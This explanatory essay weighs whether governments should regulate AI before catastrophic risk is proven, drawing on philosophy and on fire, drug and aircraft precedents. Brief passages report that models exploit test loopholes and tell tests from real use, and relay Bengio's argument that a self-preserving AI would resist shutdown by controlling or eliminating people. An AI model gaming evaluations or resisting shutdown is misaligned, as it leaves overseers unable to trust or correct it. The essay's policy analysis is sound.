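# Whether to regulate AI before catastrophic risk is proven

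## The dispute and the terms it turns on

Governments have to decide whether to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone can show whether the catastrophic dangers it might pose are real. This dispute is more about policy than computer science, because people who agree on everything that present systems do can still disagree on whether a law should restrict the next ones. Most of the dispute concerns general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots and software agents, which performs many kinds of task where older AI performed one.

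A legislator considering the question in December 2026 faces a technology that changes within months. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), by the end of 2025 AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight) could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, one of the leading developers, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer of 2026. But Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety Report, estimates in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that legislation, regulatory bodies and treaties take many years to put in place, if not decades. He wrote that essay after the Seoul AI summit of May 2024.

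The worst harm in question is human extinction. *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, reports that in September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic went public with his fear that AI would escape human control, and that US lawmakers responded with calls for new rules. Other informed people think such fears are overdone. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an editorial by Bloomberg's editors published in The Korea Times, points to three broad reviews of the field as signs that no expert consensus supports the extinction scenarios. That may well be correct, but legislators also have no expert consensus that disaster won't happen.

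### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call this predicament the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence of how the systems affect society. A government that acts early must therefore rely on limited evidence. Bengio and colleagues warn that early interventions may be ineffective or even harmful, and that ineffective ones may become entrenched. But waiting for conclusive data could leave society vulnerable to serious harm in the meantime.

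The two wordings describe different problems. A useless rule wastes little if it lapses after two years, but if it stays in force it wastes resources every year and lets legislators believe they have dealt with the matter. A harmful rule is worse than no rule from the day it takes effect. For example, if a government made every developer pass a safety test that had little to do with real danger, companies would spend their safety budgets on passing it, and the public would take a pass as a guarantee of safety.

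The dilemma is harder for some dangers than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity, but the evidence they find for dangers that depend on what future systems will be able to do consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. A legislator can thus write a law against AI-assisted fraud without taking a view on the risk of human extinction. Bengio and colleagues recommend no policy for the harder cases, though Bengio himself argues separately for early action.

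### The basic terms

A decision involves *risk* when the probabilities are known, and *uncertainty* when they are unknown or disputed. A car insurer deals with risk, because it can use the records of millions of drivers to predict fairly accurately how many will crash next year. Someone who lends money to a friend for a kind of business that nobody has tried before deals with uncertainty. AI catastrophe is also a matter of uncertainty, because there is no series of past cases to count.

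AI differs from both examples in another respect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers build AI systems and how societies govern them, and so is not fixed. If he is right, legislators need at least two estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe, one with the proposed rule and one without it.

*Catastrophic and existential risk.* A catastrophic risk is the possibility of a very large disaster, one that causes mass deaths or worse. An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Every existential risk is also catastrophic, but most catastrophes leave survivors who recover and learn from them.

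Drafters of laws often set a far lower threshold for catastrophe than either definition suggests. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proposal counts an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. A severe hailstorm can do that much damage. The low threshold is practical because a court can apply it by counting casualties, whereas it could not measure humanity's prospects. It also means that two people discussing "catastrophic AI risk" may be thinking of events that differ in size by a factor of a hundred million, and that good evidence for the small event is not yet evidence for the large one.

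A regulator can err by restricting something harmless, which is a *false alarm*, or by permitting something harmful, which is a *missed danger*. A smoke detector gives a false alarm when burnt toast sets it off, and misses a danger when it fails to sound during a fire. Making the detector more sensitive means it will miss fewer fires but go off more often over toast. Reducing both errors requires a better detector, which in the AI dispute means better evidence.

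Acting early can also fail when the danger is real but the rule does nothing about it, a case that neither term covers. Someone can therefore oppose a particular AI law and still fully believe in the danger.

The law can set rules before harm occurs (*ex ante*) or impose liability afterward (*ex post*). A speed limit applies to every driver, including those who would never have hit anyone, while liability applies after a crash, when a court orders the driver who caused it to pay. Liability requires much less foresight from legislators, because the court has an actual injury before it, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful in advance. But it needs an injured party who can sue, proof of who caused the harm, and a defendant with enough money. A company that causes a loss ten times its own worth can still lose only what it has, so the deterrent weakens as the possible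 harm grows, and after an extinction no court would be left to hear a claim. Liability is therefore a serious alternative to prior rules for harms of ordinary size, but a poor one for catastrophes.

### The kinds of evidence on offer

Laboratory tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous under the tester's conditions. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. But results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be afterwards, a problem they call the "evaluation gap". Tests often overstate a system's abilities, because real tasks are messier than test questions. They can also make a system look safer than it is, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test.

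Tests can also be inconclusive. In 2025 several companies tested whether their new models could help novices make biological weapons. They could not rule it out, but they also could not show that a novice would succeed, because it is hard to judge how much material obstacles, rather than missing knowledge, hold novices back. The companies released the models with additional safeguards without waiting for proof of the risk. Legislators face a similar problem on a larger scale.

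An incident can show that a failure happens in practice and that existing safeguards did not stop it. But people who accept the same facts may still disagree about whether they reveal a deep danger or careless engineering, as with the rogue-agent incidents of 2026. Forecasts can show how worried experts are and how widely they differ, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the forecasts against.

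A theoretical argument can show that a danger follows if certain assumptions hold. In a typical example, Bengio argues that an AI system with a goal of preserving itself would resist being switched off, and that it could plausibly do so by controlling or getting rid of the people able to switch it off. Few readers will dispute that inference, but there is disagreement about the premise that a system would come to have such a goal. Bengio answers that a small minority of people might give it one on purpose, or that the goal might emerge as a side effect of innocent instructions, and he grants that scientists disagree about this. Laboratory tests can provide evidence about that premise, so the theoretical and experimental evidence are more informative together than separately.

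### The main positions

Those who want to regulate AI now start from the size of the possible loss. Bengio holds that, with stakes this high, one should have very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. This moves the burden of proof, the duty to supply evidence, from those who warn of the risk to those who offer reassurance. He and Bloomberg's editors draw opposite lessons from the same disagreement among experts because he looks for evidence that AI is safe, while they look for evidence that the worst is likely.

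Supporters of acting now disagree about what to do. Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wants to slow the race while models are around the human level, so that companies have time to test them. Amodei also wants a slower pace, but according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* he considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would then have to decide when improvement across many abilities becomes unlawful. Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation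 has drawn the complaint that his company exaggerates the danger or seeks rules that favour it.

Others would wait for demonstrated harm, arguing that nobody can write a sensible rule for a system nobody has seen. Bengio summarizes this argument before rejecting it: human-level AI does not exist, and nobody knows what it will look like, so there is nothing yet to regulate. Few politicians state this position so clearly, though President Donald Trump comes closest. The Associated Press reports in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* that he has repeatedly said little regulation is needed, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him opposing "anything to control or stifle" the technology. Yet he has also urged care, and in The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* he tells an interviewer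 that he and Xi both want AI regulations for safety. He objects to strict rules, but that falls short of promising to leave AI alone until it causes harm.

A third group focuses on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Bloomberg's editors, in The Korea Times, want Congress to see that critical infrastructure is hardened against AI-enabled cyberattacks. They also want defensive technology in as many legitimate hands as possible. A divided legislature can support such measures without settling the larger dispute, because a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is better off whether or not the attacker used AI. Bengio and colleagues add that developers' safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents. But society cannot recover from extinction, so relying on resilience is a much bigger concession for anyone who takes that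 risk seriously than for the editors, who think it improbable.

Some lawmakers also support rules that gather evidence while leaving most development free of restrictions. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, wants third parties to evaluate AI systems robustly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, has proposed that companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Such duties address the evidence dilemma directly by shortening the wait for good evidence, but they also burden companies. Matt Schruers, who heads an association of technology companies, warned on the same panel that requirements that differ from state to state weigh most heavily on small businesses. Reporting a danger also does not remove it, so someone must still decide how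 to respond.

People combine these positions. Bloomberg's editors want both resilience and confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities, and Amodei wants both a slower pace and independent evaluators inside the companies. The positions don't follow party lines either. Fiefia is a Republican, but a Republican White House opposed his bill and called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

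### Policy in early December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. States have begun to write their own, and California's is already in force. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November and take control in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but Trump can still veto bills. In the European Union, authorities have had the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Legislators there have postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

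## In what sense waiting is a choice

European legislators voted to postpone the duties on high-risk AI systems, so anyone who dislikes the delay knows whom to blame. A legislature that never takes up an AI bill leaves no such record. Supporters of early regulation say that it has made a decision all the same. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI development continues while the authority waits.
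2. What happens in the meantime depends partly on what the authority does.
3. The authority could act, and it knows this.
4. So waiting is a decision, and the authority is responsible for the consequences.

"Responsible" here means answerable, which is weaker than being at fault. A doctor who decides to watch a lump for three months before operating may well be right. But if the patient asks why, the doctor has to give a reason beyond not having done anything yet.

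### Testing the premises

AI development has continued so far, as the Safety Report's figures on programming tasks show. Bengio has sometimes heard people talk as though AI would never get beyond its current abilities, which he finds misleading. But development could stop. If every leading developer voluntarily paused for a year, a legislature that waited out that year would lose little. Safety research also continues while legislatures wait, so both the danger and the means of dealing with it may grow.

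Some people deny the second premise because they think it is too late to control AI, which will develop in the same way whatever governments do. If so, a government that waits is not responsible for the outcome. Bengio grants that researchers may already have found most of the scientific principles needed for human-level AI. But he replies that people can still influence how others develop and use it, and that merely making a catastrophe less likely would be worth the effort. This reply is more convincing for the United States, where several leading developers are based, than for a small country with none. The small country can decide which systems its hospitals buy, but it can do little about a system that escapes control abroad.

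It is also hard to say what would happen if the authority did nothing. One reader contrasted AI with asteroids in a comment on AI as Normal Technology's 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because there would be no AI without human activity, and companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of making a product that sells. This makes it hard to give a single figure for the risk, but the second premise requires only that events would go differently with the rule than without it.

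The third premise is about ability and knowledge. After the public warnings of September 2026, few members of Congress could claim they hadn't been told of the danger. Ability is more complicated, because a legislature isn't one person. Most members might want some AI law while no particular bill has majority support, in which case most could truthfully say they had tried to act. If Congress passed a bill and the president vetoed it, only the president would have chosen to wait. The argument therefore works better against a named person or body with the power to act than against "the government" or "society".

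### Forced options

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), a lecture on religious faith, the American philosopher William James called this kind of choice *forced*, meaning that it leaves no possibility of not choosing. Choosing whether to go out with or without an umbrella is not forced, because you can stay at home, but choosing whether to accept a given truth or go without it is. In another of his examples, a man who hesitates indefinitely to propose to a woman loses the chance to marry her as surely as if he had married someone else.

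By this definition, a legislature cannot avoid the choice between having a testing requirement this year and not having one. It can avoid choosing between a testing requirement and a ban on superintelligence by adopting neither, and it can avoid declaring AI either dangerous or safe.

That conclusion is a little too easy, because anyone can turn any proposal into a forced option by phrasing it as "do this or don't". You are either learning the trombone or not, but that doesn't make it a weighty decision. James called a forced option *genuine* only if it was also *living*, so that both alternatives strike the person as real possibilities, and *momentous*, so that the stakes are high, the opportunity is unique and the decision cannot easily be undone.

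Much of the disagreement about AI concerns these two further conditions. Whether an option is living depends on who faces it, so a legislator who regards AI catastrophe as science fiction will not feel that she is choosing anything. Whether it is momentous depends on what can no longer be done after the delay. A legislature that rejects a reporting duty in January can usually adopt it in June. But if a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, Bengio points out, nobody can fix the copies when someone later discovers a vulnerability. Waiting until after such a release is therefore a much bigger decision than postponing a reporting duty by a few months.

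James also thought forced options were unusual. Scientists can nearly always keep an open mind until the evidence arrives, and even in ordinary life, he wrote, the need to act is seldom so urgent that a false belief is better than none. He made an exception for courts, which have to decide on the best evidence available at the time. A legislature also has to decide on the evidence available, but unlike a court, it can't be compelled to take up a question.

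### Suspending belief and suspending action

James was arguing against the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." Clifford's main example counts against waiting for proof of AI's dangers, although the principle alone seems to support it. A shipowner suspects that his old ship is unsafe, talks himself out of his doubts and lets it sail full of emigrants, and it sinks. Clifford blames him for believing the ship was safe without having had it inspected, and says he would have been just as guilty if it had arrived.

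In Clifford's second example, some agitators accuse their neighbours of stealing children, and a commission finds the neighbours innocent on evidence that the agitators could easily have obtained themselves. Campaigners for early regulation who announce a danger without investigating it break the same rule as the shipowner. The rule therefore favours investigating the danger, but it doesn't favour either early regulation or waiting.

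The rule also concerns belief, while a legislature mainly has to decide what to do. Clifford allowed that it is often our duty to act on probabilities that don't justify belief, partly because we get better evidence by acting and watching the results. A legislator can decline for as long as she likes to judge whether AI will cause a catastrophe, or even how likely one is. But she cannot suspend action in the same way, because on any given day the law either restricts the developer or leaves it free.

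Both philosophers thought belief and action were harder to separate than this suggests. James held that belief is measured by action, so forbidding us to believe something also forbids us to act on it. Clifford thought that a person with a strong belief cannot investigate fairly. They may be right about individuals, but institutions separate the two every day. A town council, for example, can require fire extinguishers in a theatre even if no councillor believes it will burn down.

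### Three things people call waiting

People use the word "waiting" for at least three different courses, and the argument bears on each of them differently.

An authority may ignore the matter, as in the shipowner's case. The argument applies most strongly here, because the authority has neither judged the danger nor arranged for anyone else to do so. It is responsible for failing to look even if no harm follows.

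An authority may instead defer a decision while it learns. It can then say what fact it is waiting for, who will establish it and on what date it will reconsider. A minister who says that more research is needed but funds none and sets no date is ignoring the matter. The European postponement has end dates, but whether it counts as a plan to learn depends on what the authorities do in the meantime. Deciding whether the learning is worth the delay requires a separate calculation.

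Finally, an authority may examine the matter and conclude that doing nothing would be better than any proposed rule. Waiting is then obviously a choice, and the authority already knows it, so its critics have to show that its reasons are bad.

The same official may do all three within a year and describe them in the same words. Asking what an authority has done since it last declined to act is therefore more useful than asking whether it is "waiting".

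### Doing and allowing

Someone might accept all this and still feel that a government does less wrong by allowing harm than by causing it. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, think doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all their opponents disagree.

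It isn't always clear whether a government has caused a harm or merely allowed it. *Doing and allowing, threats and sequences* (Woollard 2008) examines an influential account of this distinction by the philosopher Philippa Foot. On the best version of the account, a person brings about a result exactly when their conduct is part of the sequence of events that produced it. Suppose a company builds a model and a terrorist uses it to make a pathogen. The sequence includes what the company and the terrorist did, and a government that merely failed to legislate seems to be outside it. This is harder to say of a government that paid for the model or stopped its own states from regulating it. Woollard calls the account promising but incomplete, because it doesn't yet explain what makes something part of a sequence.

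Scholars also dispute whether the distinction applies to governments at all. Sunstein and Vermeule, in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that it is misleading when applied to governments, because government is "a special kind of moral agent". They reason that if executions deterred murder, a state that refused to execute murderers would be trading some lives for others. Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, replies that a government can have special duties without its failure to deter murders being morally equivalent to killing. Hosein (2011), in *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, also defends the distinction, which he sees in the protections given to criminal defendants. Courts free some guilty people for lack of proof, and some of them will offend again, but most of us would think worse of a state that knowingly jailed the innocent.

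The Hands and Cities blog post *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* objects that the distinction doesn't matter in the right way to the people who might be harmed. This is a good objection, but it applies to regulating as well as to waiting. A person who dies in a pandemic made with AI gains nothing from learning that the government only allowed it, and neither does a patient who dies because a rule delayed the AI system that would have found a cure.

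A government that waits must justify waiting, whether or not doing harm is worse than allowing it. A harbour inspector who let Clifford's unseaworthy ship sail would only have allowed the drownings, but he would still have to explain himself, because preventing them was his job. If doing harm is worse, though, a government needs a stronger reason to inflict a loss through regulation than to leave a risk of the same size alone.

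### The reversal test

A less respectable reason for preferring to do nothing is that people like whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines *status quo bias* as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. It cites a survey of electricity customers in California. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3% preferred to keep their service, and only 5.8% wanted the more reliable one. The paper also mentions a related *omission bias*, a preference for a harm from inaction over a smaller harm from action.

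Their test for the bias is to ask someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity whether it would be good to reduce it. If reducing it would be bad too, the person should explain why the present amount is the best one. Most possible amounts aren't the best, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were.

Suppose the law gives outside testers thirty days with each new model before its release, and a legislator opposes raising this to sixty. If she would cut it to fifteen, she wants less regulation and has no special attachment to the current period. If she wouldn't, she should explain why thirty days is right. A campaigner who opposes the cut to fifteen should likewise say whether he would accept sixty and, if not, explain why thirty is right. Once a rule is in force, status quo bias favours keeping it.

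The test also applies where no such rule exists. A legislature can't require fewer than zero days of testing, but it could make the law more lenient in another way, such as by exempting developers from liability for the harm their systems cause. A legislator who thinks we know too little to impose new duties can be asked whether we know enough to grant that exemption. If she opposes both, she must believe that present law is about as strict as it should be, which is a substantial claim about AI.

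She may have a good answer. Bostrom and Ord accept that making a change can be more trouble than it is worth even when the result would be better, as may be true of a switch to metric units in the United States. Companies and officials have to learn every new rule, and a rule for a fast-moving technology may need replacing before they have learned it. She might also appeal to risk, but Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains.

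They note that "status quo" can mean either the present amount of something or whatever results if nobody intervenes. With AI, the two differ. If a river rises every year, a town that leaves its flood wall at the same height is less protected each year. Similarly, a legislature that leaves AI law unchanged while the systems become more capable may be accepting a different level of risk each year.

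Bostrom and Ord use the two meanings to build a *double reversal test*. Suppose that insurers have long made developers test their models, and then stop. Should the state require the tests, to keep protection where it was? If so, suppose that the insurers later start again. Should the state now repeal its requirement? Anyone who would keep it has some reason to want it even if the insurers had never stopped. The test shows no such reason for someone who would repeal it as a duplicate, so it doesn't change their view of state testing.

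Neither test can settle a dispute about AI law. Both are meant for quantities that can vary continuously, and they are less conclusive about large changes such as a ban. They may also be less useful for economic policy, where Bostrom and Ord suspect that the bias is weaker. Finally, the tests deal only with consequences, and some of the best reasons for not regulating don't concern consequences.

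### Whether restricting needs more justification than permitting

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that waiting is a choice, but they deny that a government needs the same sort of justification for permitting AI development as for restricting it. Their argument starts from the claim that power is legitimate only if those who exercise it can justify it to the public. They write that a core principle of liberal democracy is that the state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject." They place the belief that AI may well destroy humanity in this category, because no available method of estimating the probability would oblige a sceptic to accept the result. In their view, a government therefore may not restrict AI development on the basis of that belief.

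Explanation matters more when a policy imposes large losses that fall unevenly. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly. Researchers and small companies that build on open models would face a definite loss, and the government would have to persuade them to accept that loss to prevent a speculative future danger. They call the burden of evidence "asymmetric", meaning that people who want to restrict freedom have to justify their estimates, while their opponents don't have to produce any. They don't object if a private company relies on a forecast it can't justify to others, because the company isn't governing anyone.

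This is a strong objection, and the reversal test doesn't answer it, because the objection rests on what the state owes its citizens, not on a preference for the status quo. The criminal court is again a good comparison. Acquitting is as much a decision as convicting, but a judge does her duty if she acquits for lack of proof and fails in it if she convicts because the defendant has no alibi.

The main reply is that the state also owes something to the people exposed to the risk. Bengio describes AI risk as an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who profit from creating it. A defendant who hasn't been proved guilty is entitled to go home, but it is much less obvious that a company is entitled to expose millions of strangers to a possible danger because nobody has proved that the danger is real. Those strangers can ask for a justification too, and a reasonable person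 doesn't have to accept "we weren't sure it would hurt you." The belief that advanced AI will be safe is also controversial. Bengio adds that somebody will decide which systems are too dangerous to release openly, and that in a democracy this should be an elected government rather than a chief executive.

This reply needs a limit, however. If exposure to any imaginable danger gave people a claim to protection, the state could justify any restriction, even one meant to defend us against aliens. People have that claim only once somebody has given a reason to think the danger is real, and how good the reason must be depends on the standard of proof.

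Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. A second reader of the essay asked how they can be confident of that if nobody can forecast these matters reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that governments should act, and should choose policies that fit a range of estimates of the risk and would help even if it were negligible. The reader agreed, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

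The objection is partly right. A government needs reasons it can state in public for any restriction, and it needs much better reasons for a ban than for a duty to report accidents, because a ban takes away much more freedom. But a government that leaves a dangerous activity alone also owes an explanation to the people in danger, even if a less demanding one than it would owe to a company it shut down.

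### Acting early is also a choice

Everything said here about waiting also applies to regulation. A government that passes an AI law in 2027 knows that it could have waited, and the consequences depend partly on the law it passes. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, the government is responsible for the benefits it prevented. Having felt that it had to do something would be as poor an excuse as being undecided is for a government that waited.

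James ended his lecture with a passage from the judge James Fitzjames Stephen, who imagined travellers caught in a snowstorm on a mountain pass. They will freeze to death if they stand still and fall to their deaths if they take the wrong path, and they do not know for certain that there is a right one. People who want early regulation tend to focus on the danger of standing still, and their opponents on the danger of taking the wrong path, but the travellers face both. It is true that standing still is a choice, and saying so may prompt the travellers to examine their options, but it doesn't show them which option to take.

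## Fire exits, drug trials and aircraft certification as precedents

Supporters of early regulation often point out that the law already requires precautions against dangers nobody has proved. A theatre must have fire exits before it has ever had a fire. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same comparison with nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, wants an approval process for AI like the one for drugs. As an argument, the analogy runs as follows:

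1. The law requires safeguards for every building, drug and aircraft before anyone shows that the particular one is dangerous.
2. Those requirements are reasonable.
3. Advanced AI systems resemble buildings, drugs and aircraft in the ways that make the requirements reasonable.
4. So it is reasonable to require safeguards for an AI system before anyone shows that it is dangerous.

Hardly anyone objects to fire exits, so the dispute is about whether AI is similar enough for the precedent to apply. Even if it is, the precedent supports having safeguards of some kind but doesn't establish how strict they should be, since exit doors and a ban on theatres would both protect people from theatre fires.

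### How the three regimes work

A building inspector checks whether everyone could get out of a theatre if it caught fire, without estimating how likely a fire is. Under the International Building Code, which most American states and cities use in some form, the designer first works out how many people a room can hold. The code allows one person for every 7 square feet in a hall with loose chairs, so a hall of 7,000 square feet can hold 1,000 people. It needs at least three exits, and its doorways must normally provide 0.2 inches of width per person, or 200 inches in total. The doors must open in the direction of escape. An inspector can check these requirements by looking at the exits and measuring them, and they help people escape whatever starts the fire.

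A drug company has a heavier duty, because it must produce evidence about each drug it wants to sell. It first studies toxicity and dose in the laboratory and in animals, then tests the drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people and looks for a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to a few hundred patients and gives a first indication of whether the drug works. Phase 3 typically involves 300 to 3,000 patients and usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate AI in a similar way, reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then have six to ten months to decide whether to approve the drug.

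Even drug trials can miss rare side effects. Suppose that 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them suffers liver failure. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The trial is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but it can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 5,000 from zero. If a million people later took the drug, a rate of 1 in 5,000 would mean 200 cases. The FDA therefore continues to monitor drugs after approving them.

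An aircraft maker must satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a design is safe before it can sell aircraft of that type. The company and the FAA agree on ground and flight tests, which the company carries out on prototypes. The strictest requirement covers catastrophic failures, meaning those that would destroy the aircraft. No single fault may cause one, and FAA guidance allows each kind to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

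Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from accident records. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of such accidents, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred potentially catastrophic system failures and divided that rate equally among them, which allows each to occur once per billion hours.

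Nobody can demonstrate such a low rate by flying. It would take three billion flight hours without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for the drug trial, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to fly them. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the parts, and the accuracy of the result depends on how well they know the ways the aircraft can fail. If each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, which is within the target. But if an engine burst that cuts both systems happens once in a hundred million hours, the true rate is ten times the target.

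### The disasters behind the rules

On 30 December 1903 a stage light set fire to the scenery at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago, which had opened five weeks earlier. The fire killed 602 people, many of whom couldn't find or open the exits. The owners had advertised the theatre as fireproof but opened it without complying with the city's existing fire ordinances. On 25 March 1911 a fire at the Triangle Waist Company in New York killed 146 garment workers, some of whom had found a door locked. The state set up a commission to investigate factories and passed more than thirty new laws over the next few years.

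American drug makers had no duty to test for toxicity when S. E. Massengill began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937. The company had dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. According to *Certified Safe*, its laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance before 633 shipments went out. The drug killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995). The FDA could seize it only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. Congress then passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which became law on 25 June 1938. A company now had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days.

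That deadline mattered when a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for more evidence, and each request reset the deadline. Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Hamburg, in *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone*, written when she headed the FDA, credits Kelsey's vigilance with sparing the United States. But about 20,000 Americans had taken the drug in an unregulated trial, and the FDA ties 17 births of deformed infants in the country to thalidomide. On 10 October 1962 President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and required the FDA to explicitly approve a new drug before it could go on sale.

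The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. One broke up near Elba on 10 January 1954, killing 35 people. The airline grounded its Comets, modified them without knowing the cause, and resumed flights in March. On 8 April another broke up near Naples, killing 21. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the metal tore from fatigue. De Havilland had tested a section of cabin for fatigue, and it had lasted far longer than the cabins of the aircraft that crashed. But its engineers had first put that section under much higher pressure, which made its metal more resistant to fatigue than that of the Comets in service.

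The Boeing 737 MAX went through modern certification and still crashed twice within five months. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty reading from one sensor caused software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct this failure within seconds, so it did not class the failure as catastrophic, and the one-in-a-billion target didn't apply. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

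### Proof about one item and proof about the class

Fire codes and drug-trial rules apply before anyone has proved that a particular theatre or drug is dangerous, but governments adopted them after disasters involving other theatres and drugs. An inspector can require exits without proof that a particular theatre will burn, because everyone knows that theatres burn. The FDA can require trials of a drug that looks harmless because other drugs that looked harmless have killed people. Someone who opposes AI regulation can therefore accept fire-exit rules and still argue that AI, as a class, has not had a disaster like the Iroquois Theatre fire.

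This weakens the slogan that prevention comes before proof, but the history doesn't show that it was right to wait for the disasters. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how, by 1937, people widely recognised that the old drug law was obsolete and had resolved most of their arguments about its replacement. The bill had been in Congress for five years, according to the FDA. Senator Estes Kefauver had likewise held hearings, before thalidomide became a scandal, on the poor evidence that drugs worked. In both cases Congress had much of the knowledge it needed before it was willing to act. Anyone who cites these laws as a reason to wait would have to explain what legislators learned from the 105 deaths that they wouldn't have learned from a toxicity test on animals.

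Disasters did, however, teach regulators what to require. After the Comet crashes, engineers knew they had to test a whole pressurised fuselage for fatigue, and to use one they had not accidentally strengthened. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives a similar reason for having opposed binding AI rules in 2023 and 2024. He believed then that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but nobody knew how the risk would appear or how best to test for it. A law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real danger. By June 2026 he thought the risks were "clearly here" and called for rules modelled on the FAA's.

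Amodei, who uses the aircraft analogy to argue for regulation, wanted evidence that AI models as a class can be dangerous before he endorsed binding rules. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, notes that some people doubt the model is so dangerous, but that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft took the threat seriously enough to join an effort to repair the weaknesses it found. Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and opposes heavy regulation, so his agreement is more telling than Amodei's account of his own company's product. This evidence concerns only cyberattacks. Amodei writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may come not far behind, but these are predictions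 and do not yet prove that the class is dangerous.

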